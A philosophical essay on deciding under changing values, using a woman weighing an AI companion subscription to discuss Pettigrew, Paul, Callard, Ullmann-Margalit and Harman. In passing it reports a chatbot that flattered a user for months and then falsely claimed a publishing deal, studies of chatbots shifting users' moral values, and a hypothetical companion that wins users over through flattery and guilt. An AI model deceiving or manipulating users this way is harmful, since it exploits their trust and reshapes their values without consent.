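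The third possibility is that a person's later wants will interfere with her present plans. Suppose someone most wants a demanding career, would settle for a moderately demanding one, and dreads a string of temporary jobs. She foresees a strong desire for children, which would probably ruin the demanding career and leave her with the temporary jobs. She should therefore train for the moderately demanding career. MacIntosh compares the foreseen desire to a force of nature, which she must work with or around. The desire changes what she can expect to achieve, but it is not one of her reasons for choosing.

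On this account Maya can take her future self entirely seriously. If her employer were going to install the companion regardless, she might save for the subscription, or arrange a regular dinner with friends because she expects to stop arranging dinners herself. MacIntosh adds that making her serve values she doesn't yet hold would show less respect for her reasons. She should act on her present values until they change, and then on her new ones.

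If this reply is right, though, someone who cared nothing for her later self, and whose projects all ended tonight, would have no reason to pack the lunch. MacIntosh can accept that, but Nagel would call it the original absurdity. A critical present-aim theorist could say that reason requires some concern for one's own future, which seems right. But Maya would still have to use her present values to decide which of her later wants she must satisfy for her life to go well.

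### When the present keeps moving

Standing by one's present values is harder when they change a little at a time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he is offered the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because with 99% of his pacifism he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives.

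Suppose the offer is repeated, and the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95% but no further. After five pills, the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth. He cares slightly less about pacifism, so he is comfortable with 90%. Once he reaches 90%, he is comfortable with 85%. Each choice is sensible by the values he holds when he makes it, but together the choices turn him into the murderer he originally refused to become.

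Maya's subscription renews every month. If her attachment to her friends is 100 now and she is willing to lose another five points at each renewal, it will be 40 after twelve renewals. She would have rejected that outright in the first month. If she wants to stand by the values she has tonight, it isn't enough to consult the values she has at each renewal.

The essay's remedy is a fence, an arbitrary limit that Gandhi commits to in advance, for instance by swearing to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, however, the 95% Gandhi would prefer a fence at 90%. So the present-aim theory gives the original Gandhi a reason to set the limit and the 95% Gandhi a reason to break it. A defender who says the original Gandhi should prevail needs a further reason to favour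 the values a person had before the process began.

### Room to grow

Someone who held strictly to this position might have the same values at sixty as she had at twenty. Pettigrew takes this problem seriously. He thinks that someone who would accept any change of values to get more of what she would then want hardly counts as valuing anything, but he also wants it to be reasonable for people to escape their present values, so that they don't become parochial.

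A person's present values can sometimes give them reason to replace those values. MacIntosh mentions a man who wants to be attractive to women and learns that wanting it puts them off. To get what he wants, he should try to stop wanting it. A person may also give up a value that can no longer be served. If peaches became extinct, a devoted peach collector could take up philosophy without going against his old value. But many of the changes in values that come with growing up serve none of a person's earlier aims and may defeat some of them. MacIntosh calls such changes non-rational when they are inevitable, and leaves open whether it is rational to act on the resulting values.

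Second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, can give a person a reason to change that comes from their present outlook. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but wishes he were a little less like that. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who gets the balance right, would gradually change him. This gives him a reason to see more of her, even though his present tastes would keep him at his desk. On this approach, a person facing a change of values should favour the first-order values she would prefer to have. Harry Frankfurt made second-order preferences central to the philosophy of the will, and Pettigrew finds something close to this solution in Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions.

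Maya could then judge each change she forecasts separately. She would rather not become someone who prefers an AI to her friends, so she has a reason to avoid that change. If she also admired people who go out of their way to help strangers and wished she were more like them, she would have a reason to welcome the change in her moral views.

Pettigrew has two objections. The first is that Maya's second-order preferences will probably change as well, so her two selves will disagree about those too. She could appeal to her third-order preferences, but those may also change, and so on without end.

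His second objection is that it is unclear why higher-order preferences should override first-order ones. Someone who believes that it is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C has to change one of these beliefs, but could change either. A man who enjoys the *X Factor* and wishes he preferred Handel is in a similar position. He could work on his taste in music or stop being a snob. Maya, too, could end her conflict by deciding that nothing is wrong with preferring an AI. Reflection might expose confusions in her first-order preferences, but if there are none, it is hard to say by whose standards reflection would improve them.

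These objections seem to rule out using second-order preferences as a neutral way to decide between Maya's selves. They are weaker against the narrower claim that she can stand by her present outlook and still grow, because her wish to be different is part of that outlook.

### What a better-informed self would want

Another way to allow growth is to ask what Maya would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The deliberative version of the present-aim theory already does this. In Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He has no reason to drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew. On this approach, Maya should welcome a change that brings her preferences closer to those of her idealised self and resist one that takes them further away.

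The best-known version in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

The approach works well in the petrol case, where one fact corrects one mistake. Critics argue that it has problems when it is used to settle what a person should value. Somebody must choose the kind of reflection that counts. If the choice is based on Maya's actual preferences, they may conflict, and she has no way to discover that she has chosen badly. If it is based on her idealised preferences, the account is circular, because she needs to know how to idealise herself before she can find out what they are. Requiring that she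 would approve of the process afterwards doesn't help, because a cult's methods could meet that requirement.

The answer may also depend on the order of Maya's experiences. One Maya might spend six months on moral philosophy and then six with the companion, while another does the same things in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information, but the second may have read all the philosophy with the companion's comments in her head. They might reach the same answer if they went on long enough, but nothing guarantees it.

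The same starting point may lead to many ideal selves. Maya values solitude, friendship and her town, and full information won't determine how much of one to give up for another. One idealised Maya might live almost alone and write, another might run for the council, and a third might leave for a city where she could do more good. Each would be consistent and well informed, and each might think the others' lives were a waste. Maya could follow the one most like her now, but that is an odd way to choose when her present self was the one that needed correcting. She could imagine them voting, but they might back the winning option for opposite reasons, and she might feel no inclination to follow it. Or she could decide for herself which of them to trust. That is probably the best of these answers, but it leaves the decision to her present self, whose ignorance was the reason for idealising.

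A related complaint is that the approach makes a person too passive. Suppose Maya had all the relevant information and asked what she should value. Telling her to value whatever she would value with full information would be useless, because she would already have it and would still need to make up her mind. On this view, some of her values are hers to choose, and no prediction can make the choice for her. She could even learn what her idealised self would want, dislike it, and reject it.

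Idealisation is still useful, especially for ruling things out. If nearly every well-informed version of Maya would be appalled to have lost all her friends, she has a good reason not to risk losing them, however much those versions disagree about everything else.

The companion is much less useful when it tells Maya that she would agree with it on reflection. She should ask how long that reflection would last, what she would read and whom she would talk to. If she would spend a year talking with the companion, the prediction may well be accurate, but the companion would be helping to make it come true. If it can persuade people of either side of the housing question, it could predict that she would come to agree with either one and be right in both cases.

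## The case for weighing present and future selves

Maya could give some weight to what she wants tonight and some to what she expects to want in a year, then choose the option that does best on balance. Pettigrew defends a compromise of this kind and has worked out how to calculate it.

### A person as a group of selves

On this view, a person is like a committee made up of her selves at different times. Pettigrew says the present self has the power to decide for all of them and will soon pass that power to the next. He compares this to a kidnapping in which only one captive can make decisions at a time, and the captives take turns. The captive whose turn it is ought to consider what the others want, because they can't act for themselves. Maya's later self can't act tonight either, although the decision will shape her life.

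Pettigrew calls the value that one self gives to a whole life, past and future included, her local utility for that life. The global utility of a life is a weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves who would live it, with weights that add up to 1. With only a present self and a later one,

global utility = (1 − w) × present self's utility + w × later self's utility,

where w is the later self's weight. A person should choose the option with the highest expected global utility. She uses only her present credences to work this out, since those should already reflect whatever she knows about her later beliefs.

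A vote among the selves would not reflect how much each of them cares. In one of Pettigrew's examples, three voters value option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Three other voters value A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, two people prefer A and one prefers B. But A has the higher average in the first group, 7 to 3, and the lower average in the second, 4 to 6, because the one person who prefers B there cares far more than the others.

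### Two decisions about adoption

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the method to two versions of a decision about whether to adopt a child. In Happy Parent, he slightly prefers to remain child-free but would come to love being a parent. In Unhappy Parent, he slightly prefers to adopt. Adopting would make him think much less of his life, but he would still prefer that life to a child-free one.

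| Case | Self | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Present self | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | Later self, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Present self | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Later self, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If he doesn't adopt, his values stay as they are. Suppose he gives his present self three-quarters of the weight. In Happy Parent, life as a parent has a global utility of

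3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38.

The child-free life has a global utility of 12, because every self who lives it values it at 12. So he should adopt, although at the moment he would rather not. In Unhappy Parent, life as a parent comes to

3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99,

against 120 for the child-free life, so he should not adopt. This is a surprising result, because he prefers parenthood now and would still prefer it afterwards. Pettigrew's defence is that it is better to have a life he values highly, with a slight regret, than one he would value very little.

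The exact weights hardly matter here, because a later self with a tenth of the weight would overturn the present self's preference in both cases. In Happy Parent, life as a parent is worth 8 + 120w, which exceeds 12 when w is above 4/120, or 1/30. In Unhappy Parent, it is worth 128 − 116w, which exceeds 120 only when w is below 8/116, or about 0.07.

### Judging a life from the inside

The sum leaves out the happy parent's low opinion of the child-free life (the 4 in the table). He would hold that opinion only if he adopted, in which case he wouldn't be living the child-free life. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives a reason for leaving such opinions out. Someone might detest both of two possible lives if he led the first, rating each at −20, and love both if he led the second, rating each at 20. Whichever he led, he would be indifferent between them, yet the second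 is clearly better for him. It doesn't matter that he would have hated the second life if he had led the first, as long as the hatred would be no better informed than the love.

Bykvist compares how much a person would favour each life while living it. His example is a philosopher who can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. The fiddler's life is better for him if he would favour it more as a fiddler than he would favour the philosopher's life as a philosopher. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist applies the same idea to what a person ought to choose.

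If only the later attitudes count, this comparison gives 128 against 12 in Happy Parent and 12 against 120 in Unhappy Parent. These verdicts match Pettigrew's without requiring any weights. But Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, and leaves conflicts between attitudes at different times to be treated separately. Maya has such a conflict, and considering only how she would feel after the change would leave out her present objections.

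The philosopher Phillip Bricker accepts something close to this. In *Prudence* (1980), he holds that a prudent person acts to get what he wants and also, where possible, makes himself want what he gets. On that advice, Maya might look for whichever companion is best at making its users content with it. Bykvist partly avoids this problem because he counts only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, but he assumes that somebody has already sorted those from the rest.

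Both accounts also depend on comparing how strongly different selves feel. Multiplying all the happy parent's later utilities by ten would change none of his choices as a parent, but it would lower the break-even weight from 1/30 to about 1/318. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring each self's attitudes from something that self is indifferent to. That would give the two selves a common zero, but it is less clear how it would give them a common unit.

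### What a strong preference can outweigh

Suppose that a person's present life is worth n, that her present self values the new life at m, and that her later self would value it at k. If m is less than n and n is less than k, the new life wins when the later self's weight is greater than

(n − m) / (k − m).

Pettigrew derives this for his police recruit. With n = 6, m = 2 and k = 18, she should join if her later self gets more than a quarter of the weight. As k grows, the required weight approaches zero.

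Maya valued her old life at 10 and the AI-centred life at 4. Suppose, for simplicity, that the year is certain to change her. If her later self valued the AI-centred life at 10, she should decline, because any average that gives some weight to the 4 is below 10. If her later self valued it at 40, she should sign up if that self had more than a sixth of the weight. At 100, that self would need more than a sixteenth, and at 604, more than a hundredth. As long as Maya gives her later self any weight, a strong enough later preference will outweigh everything she wants tonight.

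The account's weak point is that a later 100 adds the same amount to the sum whether it comes from love, skilful flattery or addiction. If Maya could foresee that a company would make her sufficiently devoted to its product, she would have a reason to sign up, even if the company offered her nothing she now values.

One way to prevent this would be to score every self's preferences on the same scale, from 0 for its lowest-ranked life to 1 for its highest. An intense preference would then count no more than a mild one. With only two lives to compare, the happy parent would never adopt unless his later self had all the weight. But both selves in Unhappy Parent rank parenthood first, so he would adopt and end up with a life he valued very little. The account needs to count strength of feeling to get that case right.

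How long the new preference lasts can also matter. Pettigrew notes that people tend to choose a career early in life, when they have many more future selves than past ones. If Maya gave each year of her life a small share of the weight, forty years of preferring the AI could add up to most of it.

### How to set the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rational constraints on the weights, and those he accepts are closer to moral ones. A person should give some weight to each of her selves because she is choosing for all of them. This obligation doesn't extend to selves with morally abhorrent values, so someone who now thinks that eating meat is seriously wrong can ignore a past self who valued it. A person may have to give more weight to selves whom the decision affects disproportionately. She can also give less weight to a self in whom she doesn't recognise herself, but she doesn't have to.

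Pettigrew thinks past selves can have a claim too, and so disagrees with Parfit's view of his own old wish to write poems. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and to study so that she would have other skills to live on. Then she lost interest in music, and her studying got her a place to read physics. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to the selves whose sacrifices put her there. Maya might similarly feel that the years she has put into her friendships deserve some weight.

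Pettigrew thinks that giving every self equal weight, though it might seem fairest, would make it too easy to abandon one's values. Imagine an activist with one past, one present and one future self. She can make her society less oppressive, which all three selves would value at 6. Or she can leave it as it is, which her past and present selves value at 2, and train herself to like it. With equal weights, she should train herself if her future self would value the oppressive society at more than 14. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Giving no weight to a self who values oppression would solve this case, but not milder ones in which someone merely sells out. He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present ones on the matters at stake.

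In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) questions how much this helps. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that by retirement she would rather give the money to charity. If she must make a binding choice now, Pettigrew's view favours the portraits because it gives more weight to selves whose values are similar to her present ones. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give her later self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Maya's later concern for strangers might deserve more weight for the same reason.

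Burri acknowledges that Pettigrew could add moral improvement to his list of considerations. But the formal theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so a person must settle most of the difficult questions before using it. Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. That seems fair, though it means the precision of the final figure is a little misleading.

Maya's later self would probably set different weights, since she would favour her own values too. Pettigrew doesn't think the present Maya has to take this into account. Someone who decides for a group should consider what the others want, but needn't ask how they would have weighed everyone's wants if they had been deciding.

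### Guessing what a later self will value

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can put numbers on some later utilities at all. If only being a parent can teach someone what it is like, he can't know beforehand how much he will value it. Pettigrew's answer is to treat this like any other uncertainty. Suppose that 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. A prospective parent who knows nothing else relevant can use those proportions as his credences, which gives parenthood an expected utility of

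0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

Paul objects that anyone who chooses this way has handed the decision over to facts about other people and is alienated from it. Pettigrew replies that he consults other parents for evidence about his own utilities. He says this differs from settling a moral question by following the majority, which would mean adopting other people's values.

Sarah Moss, another philosopher, objects that a credence can't give someone a reason to act unless it amounts to knowledge. Figures for all parents don't rule out very different figures for adoptive parents, or for people with the same support from family and friends. Pettigrew agrees that such credences aren't knowledge, but thinks the real problem is that sparse statistics don't justify them, whereas better statistics could. He also points out that by Moss's standard, a doctor couldn't act on her credence that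 a treatment will work, even if it had cured 98% of trial patients.

Pettigrew seems to have the stronger argument, but Moss's worry matters in practice for Maya. She has talked to people who spent a year with a companion, and she would need to know how many of them had close friends and liked solitude when they started. People who gave up after a month might tell her something different, and they are probably harder to find.

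### Whether Maya can leave out a manipulated self

Suppose the companion wins Maya over by flattering her and making her feel guilty whenever she logs off. By the end of the year she sincerely values the AI-centred life at 100. The rule about abhorrent values doesn't exclude her later self, because preferring an AI's company isn't abhorrent. Maya may give that later self less weight because she barely recognises her, but a weight of a little over a sixteenth is still enough to decide the matter. The happy parent may find his later self just as hard to recognise.

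Pettigrew's account of temptation would exclude some cases. He thinks that someone who gives in to a box of chocolates still values her health more than the pleasure, but an urge disrupts the usual link between her values and her actions. If Maya kept opening the app while wishing she didn't, she could similarly refuse to count the urge as a value. But the account doesn't exclude the case where she sincerely approves of her new life.

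Maya could also look at how the preference arose, since her decision may well depend on whether it was formed in a permissible way. Pettigrew comes close to this when he discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. He asks whether Bill's fear might be an impermissible way to form a preference, like a drug or a knock on the head. He answers "perhaps" but doesn't pursue the question, because his argument doesn't depend on it.

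In his paper on nudges (ways of steering people's choices without removing any options), Pettigrew objects to governments shaping what citizens ultimately want, because governments have very significant power over people's lives. His objection doesn't rest on autonomy, since nobody is the sole author of her own ends, and a citizen whom the government has changed may endorse the result on reflection. A company whose AI companion advises Maya every day might have similar power over her. That would be a good reason to restrain the company or refuse its product. It is less obviously a reason to ignore the later Maya, who would have done nothing wrong and would have to live with her earlier self's decisions.

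Unlike Parfit's young Russian, Maya can prevent her later self from existing, so she might refuse to let that self's enthusiasm count in favour of signing up. But the happy parent won't exist either if Pettigrew decides not to adopt, and he thinks the parent's love should count. To treat the two cases differently, Maya has to object to how the companion would change her. That objection has to come from outside the weighted average, which includes how much each self values a life but not how she came to value it.

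## The case for growing into new values

The answers so far treat the problem as a choice between two finished sets of values, Maya's present ones and her later ones. But people often come to care about things more gradually and deliberately than that. Someone who loves chess at forty may remember a time when she couldn't see the point of it and kept playing anyway. If she was being rational then, she was acting on a value she didn't yet have.

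### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

L. A. Paul thinks such choices are harder than they look. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) begins with Dracula offering you your only chance to become a vampire. A friend who has accepted says he is sure you'll be happy too, but you have to become a vampire to understand why. You can't imagine what his life is like. You might also wonder whether the bite has twisted his desires, so that he would recommend being a vampire whatever it was like.

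Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it. For example, nobody can explain light blue to a person who has never seen colour. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences. A transformative experience is both, and Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

This is why Paul doubts that prospective parents can put a number on parenthood. They also don't know what they will care about once they are parents. On Paul's view, both the 4 that Maya gives the AI-centred life tonight and the 10 she expects to give it later may be guesses about something she has never experienced.

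Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery, which she calls revelation. You ask whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become by living it. You can answer that now, because you already know how much you care about finding out. Maya could sign up because she is curious about who she would be after a year, or decline because she would rather not find out.

The main reply is that other people's experience can make up for our lack of our own, as Pettigrew argued with his proportions of happy and unhappy parents. In a version by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who looks into a certain box has a good experience but can't describe it. It still seems rational to look. Elizabeth Harman adds that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already has some idea of parenthood.

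Paul answers that if the sibling taught Maya enough, parenthood would no longer be transformative for Maya. As for the box, Paul repeats her objection to Pettigrew that relying on other people's verdicts isn't an authentic way to choose one's own life. The first answer keeps her definition of transformative experience intact, but few cases may meet it. The second seems too demanding, since Maya can treat the reports as evidence and still decide for herself.

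The two halves of Paul's problem are also separable in her case. A two-week trial would teach her a good deal about what the companion is like to talk to, but much less about what she will care about after fifty weeks.

AI can now produce something that resembles testimony from one's own future. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing between two options. Some then talked to an AI-generated version of themselves, thirty years older and speaking in a clone of their voice, which described life after choosing one of the options. People who met only one future self tended to move towards the option it described, whichever that was. When the system also invented a third option and a future self to describe it, more people chose a new path than in a group that had only imagined their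 futures. A vivid report from the future can evidently change people's minds even though no one has lived through what it describes, which is a reason for Maya to prefer a dull report from someone who has spent a real year with a companion.

Choosing an experience for what it reveals also has problems. Someone who has a child mainly to find out what it is like seems to overlook the child. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that the proposal gives no way to value one discovery above another. If Maya were choosing among the companion, a year in a monastery and a year on heroin, all three would be revealing.

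### Learning to value something

Callard's own account begins with a puzzle about how anyone comes to care about music, politics or motherhood. If other people and events simply made a person care, they had no part in forming their own values. But they can't have decided to care either, because they didn't yet know what was valuable about the thing they came to care about. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says that becoming someone with new values is more like learning than deciding, and she calls this process aspiration.

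Agnes Callard's standard example, from *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) and later her book *Aspiration*, is learning to appreciate classical music. Suppose a student in a music appreciation class finds most of the pieces long but suspects there is something in them she can't hear yet. If someone asks why she is spending her evening on a string quartet, she can truthfully say that she wants a good grade and would like to be cultured. She is also slightly embarrassed by that answer, because she is trying to become a person who would listen without a grade.

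Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a reason she can't fully state yet. It has a proximate face, the grade, which appeals to what she wants now, and a distal face, the value of the music, which her later self will understand much better. She then has to work at listening, playing the quartet again and again without knowing what would count as getting it right. She copies how her teacher listens, pretends even to herself that she is enjoying it, and leaves the television off. With luck she begins to notice things in the music, and the grade gradually stops mattering to her.

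A classmate who wants only the grade has what Callard calls ambition. He knows what he will get and why he wants it, so he can succeed without changing. Ambition can become aspiration, as when someone takes a job for the salary and discovers how much there is to learn about doing it well. A student whose flatmate plays quartets every evening may also end up liking them, but she wasn't trying to grasp a new value. Callard says the same of a young person who goes to Europe to "find herself" with nothing more specific in mind.

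Aspiration also differs from a sudden change in values, such as one caused by Dracula's bite or by a pill that made the student love Haydn by morning. Callard doubts that even becoming a parent changes people that suddenly. As Thomason's review of *Aspiration* describes her view, people spend a long time imagining parenthood and watching other people's children, and deciding to become a parent is one step in a gradual change.

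Someone who stands by present values may object that the student's wish to love music, like Giang's wish to be less serious, is itself a present desire and so an ordinary reason to practise. Callard replies that being dissatisfied with one's motives is an attempt to acquire a desire, and so isn't just another desire. She compares describing aspirants by what they want at each moment to describing a moving arrow by the positions it occupies.

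A present wish to change probably explains why the music student begins, but it explains less well how she later corrects herself. In the first week she might think that loving music means being moved by it. By the third month she might realise that she has been enjoying her own tears instead of listening. She is then judging herself by a standard she didn't have when she formed the wish.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critique of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants don't desire what they pursue but only respect it intellectually, and so have no reason to pursue it. Many people who end up loving music liked some of it from the start. Callard's account could allow for that, and an early liking would make an aspirant's inkling of music's value easier to trust.

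In Maya's case, the account distinguishes between the same two changes as her second-order preferences did. She can aspire to care more about strangers if she suspects that people who already do can see something she can't, but she has no such suspicion about preferring an AI to her friends.

### Opting, converting and drifting

In her 1980s essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways people enter a new life. A person opts when she faces a choice that will transform her beliefs and desires and can't be undone, and she knows this at the time. The life she turns down stays with her, and she may judge the life she chose against it. A convert also knows that her life is about to change, but doesn't feel she has a choice, and usually comes to see her old life as wrong. A drifter makes only small decisions and later sees that together they amounted to a large one.

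| | Knows the change is big | Believes she has a choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes | Edward VIII giving up the throne |
| Converting | Yes | No | St Paul |
| Drifting | No | Yes, about each small step | A career in crime that nobody planned |

Like Paul, Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people can opt rationally in the sense of choosing the best option, since the choice replaces the beliefs and desires they would use to judge it. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), her later paper on the subject, she mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having them. He had a child, became boring and was happy. She asks who can judge whether he chose rightly.

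She reasonably suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible ones. For example, a couple can live together before they marry, and Maya could try the companion for a month.

Much AI use looks like drifting. Someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, then for advice about a quarrel, and a year later she tells it about her day before she tells anyone else, without ever having decided to. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems can make a choice seem meaningful while rankings and recommendations carry people along. (Ji also describes conversion by AI, but treats it as coerced, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's convert need only feel that there is no other way.) Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, add that developers are building assistants to anticipate what a user is about to do. This saves her effort but removes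 some of the moments when she might have done something else.

People's values can drift without anyone trying to change them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a judgement after talking it over with a language model. The model's instructions named no values and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant. People's reported priorities still shifted towards personal concerns, and did so consistently across three systems. The shift was short-lived, so the experiment shows how drift might start but not that it lasts.

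Maya has made a forecast and can see how much is at stake, so she isn't a drifter tonight. She could easily become one by the fourth renewal. The small-steps strategy makes this more likely, since it works by making each decision feel ordinary. The strategy also relies on being able to go back, but Maya, like Gandhi after his fifth pill, may no longer want to. Ullmann-Margalit suspects some drifters of self-deception, and Maya would be close to it if she signed up telling herself it was only an app.

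### Whether an AI can be the mentor

Most aspirants need help from somebody who already grasps the value. An AI has advantages in that role because it can answer the same beginner's question repeatedly, discuss nearly any quartet, and set exercises for a particular pupil. *Cognifying Education* (2025) argues for AI as a tutor in practical ethics on the grounds that it can hold Socratic dialogues and give individual feedback that a classroom teacher rarely has time for. It also claims that a well-aligned AI would lack a human teacher's pride and partiality, but this assumes that the hard problem of aligning it has been solved. *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning* (Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano, 2025) connects the technology directly with Callard's idea.

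But a beginner can't yet judge the teacher. If the music student could reliably tell good teaching from bad, she would already know much of what she came to learn. She has the same problem with a human teacher, but there she can ask older pupils, try another teacher or read a critic who disagrees. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, point out that AI shapes people's aspirations in private, personalised conversations that nobody else can easily discuss, and that a few companies run most of the systems.

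Those companies may want something other than the pupil's growth, and she might not notice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same people became stricter or more lenient in their moral judgements depending on which way the chatbot pushed them, and the changes lasted for at least two weeks. Someone who had gone to the chatbot for moral education might have felt she had learned something, whichever way it pushed.

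Flattery is another danger. Callard says that flatterers tell her "You are already exactly who you should be", which is the last thing an aspirant needs to hear. She thinks the best protection is refutation, because flatterers can't refute others or admit when they have been refuted. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems after twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then falsely claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to a meeting to sign it. He may have been a true aspirant, but a mentor would have told him which poems were weak.

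A better design might help. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that personal AI advisers reason with their users and confront them with discrepancies between the values they state, the values they aspire to and how they behave. This is closer to refuting users than to praising them. An adviser that served only a user's existing preferences would fail her in another way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant that learns only from a user's past choices gives no weight to her future selves and may keep her from experiences that would help her grow. The paper proposes that the assistant update its picture of her values faster. The assistant would then keep up with her changes, but it wouldn't distinguish a value she had worked for from one it had given her.

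Using an AI as a mentor seems most defensible when the pupil can test what she has learned without it. The music student can go to a concert alone and find out whether she hears more than she used to. If Maya wants to learn concern for strangers, she can volunteer at a shelter and compare what the companion has told her with what people who have been there for ten years say. She has no such test if she is learning to enjoy the companion's company, because the companion would be both the teacher and the thing she was learning to value.

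### The recruit who works at it

Aspiration can also go badly wrong without an AI. Suppose a lonely man meets members of a cult and notices a calm in them that he has never had. He can't say what it is, but he wants to understand it. He joins, gets up at four to chant, feels nothing, and pretends that he does. He copies an older member and ignores the friends who tell him that this life isn't for him. After two years he is devoted to the leader and would give up anything for him. He had an inkling of something good and worked towards it for a long time, much as the music student did.

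Callard answers that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning what is valuable, and "you cannot learn what is not the case". If devotion to the leader is worthless, the recruit only seemed to be aspiring. This keeps the account consistent but doesn't help the recruit, who would have to know whether the devotion was worth having before he could know whether he was aspiring to it. The answer also depends on there being facts about which ways of life are valuable, and Pettigrew doubts that there are enough of them.

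It also wouldn't be enough for the value to be real. A cult might teach its members to love silence or jazz by depriving them of sleep. Callard could say that the cult did the work in that case, not its members, but this recruit did a great deal of work himself.

His inkling was still a reason to look more closely. But a proleptic reason is provisional, and how much it can justify depends on whether the person would find out if she was wrong. If the music student still hears nothing in quartets after three years of honest effort, she can conclude that they aren't for her, and her teacher may well agree. But the recruit has learned to treat every doubt as a sign that he should chant harder. Before she starts, Maya could ask the companion, and then a friend, what would count as a good reason to stop talking to it.

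## Does being glad afterwards justify the change?

After two years of chanting, the cult recruit would say he was glad he had joined. The people Maya talked to are glad they signed up for their companions, and she expects to feel the same in a year. People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it, so it is natural to count this gladness in the companion's favour. How much it should count depends on why she will be glad.

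### When gladness is a good sign

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she is choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realises that she will be glad the next day if she works, and concludes that she should. In Pettigrew's version, someone on his sofa on a cold night, with tea and a good book, goes for a run because he'll be glad he did. "Glad" here means preferring what happened to the alternative, all things considered, rather than feeling cheerful.

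This reasoning works for the run because the good it will do him after a day of sitting still is both a reason to go and the reason he will be glad tomorrow that he went. Harman thinks most cases are like this, so expecting to be glad is normally some reason to believe that an act is right. Other facts can defeat that reason. A drug might make you delighted with terrible choices, or misleading evidence might convince you that a wasted expedition had led to an important discovery.

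Neither of these problems arises for Deborah, whose case Pettigrew adapts from Harman. She has decided to have a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She now much prefers to have the healthy child. But if she conceives now, she will come to love the child she has and prefer that child to any other, including the healthy one, who would have been a different person. She will be glad she didn't wait, and she won't be confused or misinformed about anything. Her future gladness still seems a bad reason to conceive now.

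Deborah's gladness would come from loving her child, and she would love her child whether or not she had been right to conceive when she did. If she waited, she would be glad of the other child instead. The runner is different, because if he stayed in he would probably wish he had gone. If expecting to be glad were enough to justify a choice, Deborah should both conceive now and wait. Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that both choices are reasonable because Deborah will be happy either way. Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old who would love any child she had but clearly ought to wait.

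A simpler diagnosis is that a person can't justify an act by a preference that the act will cause. Harman doubts that this explains every bad case, and it also seems to rule out some good ones. The student in the music appreciation class will be glad she took it only if she takes it. But her gladness may well be a sign that quartets are worth hearing, because she would probably have stayed bored if they weren't. A better test is whether the person would have been just as glad if the act had been a mistake, as Deborah would have been.

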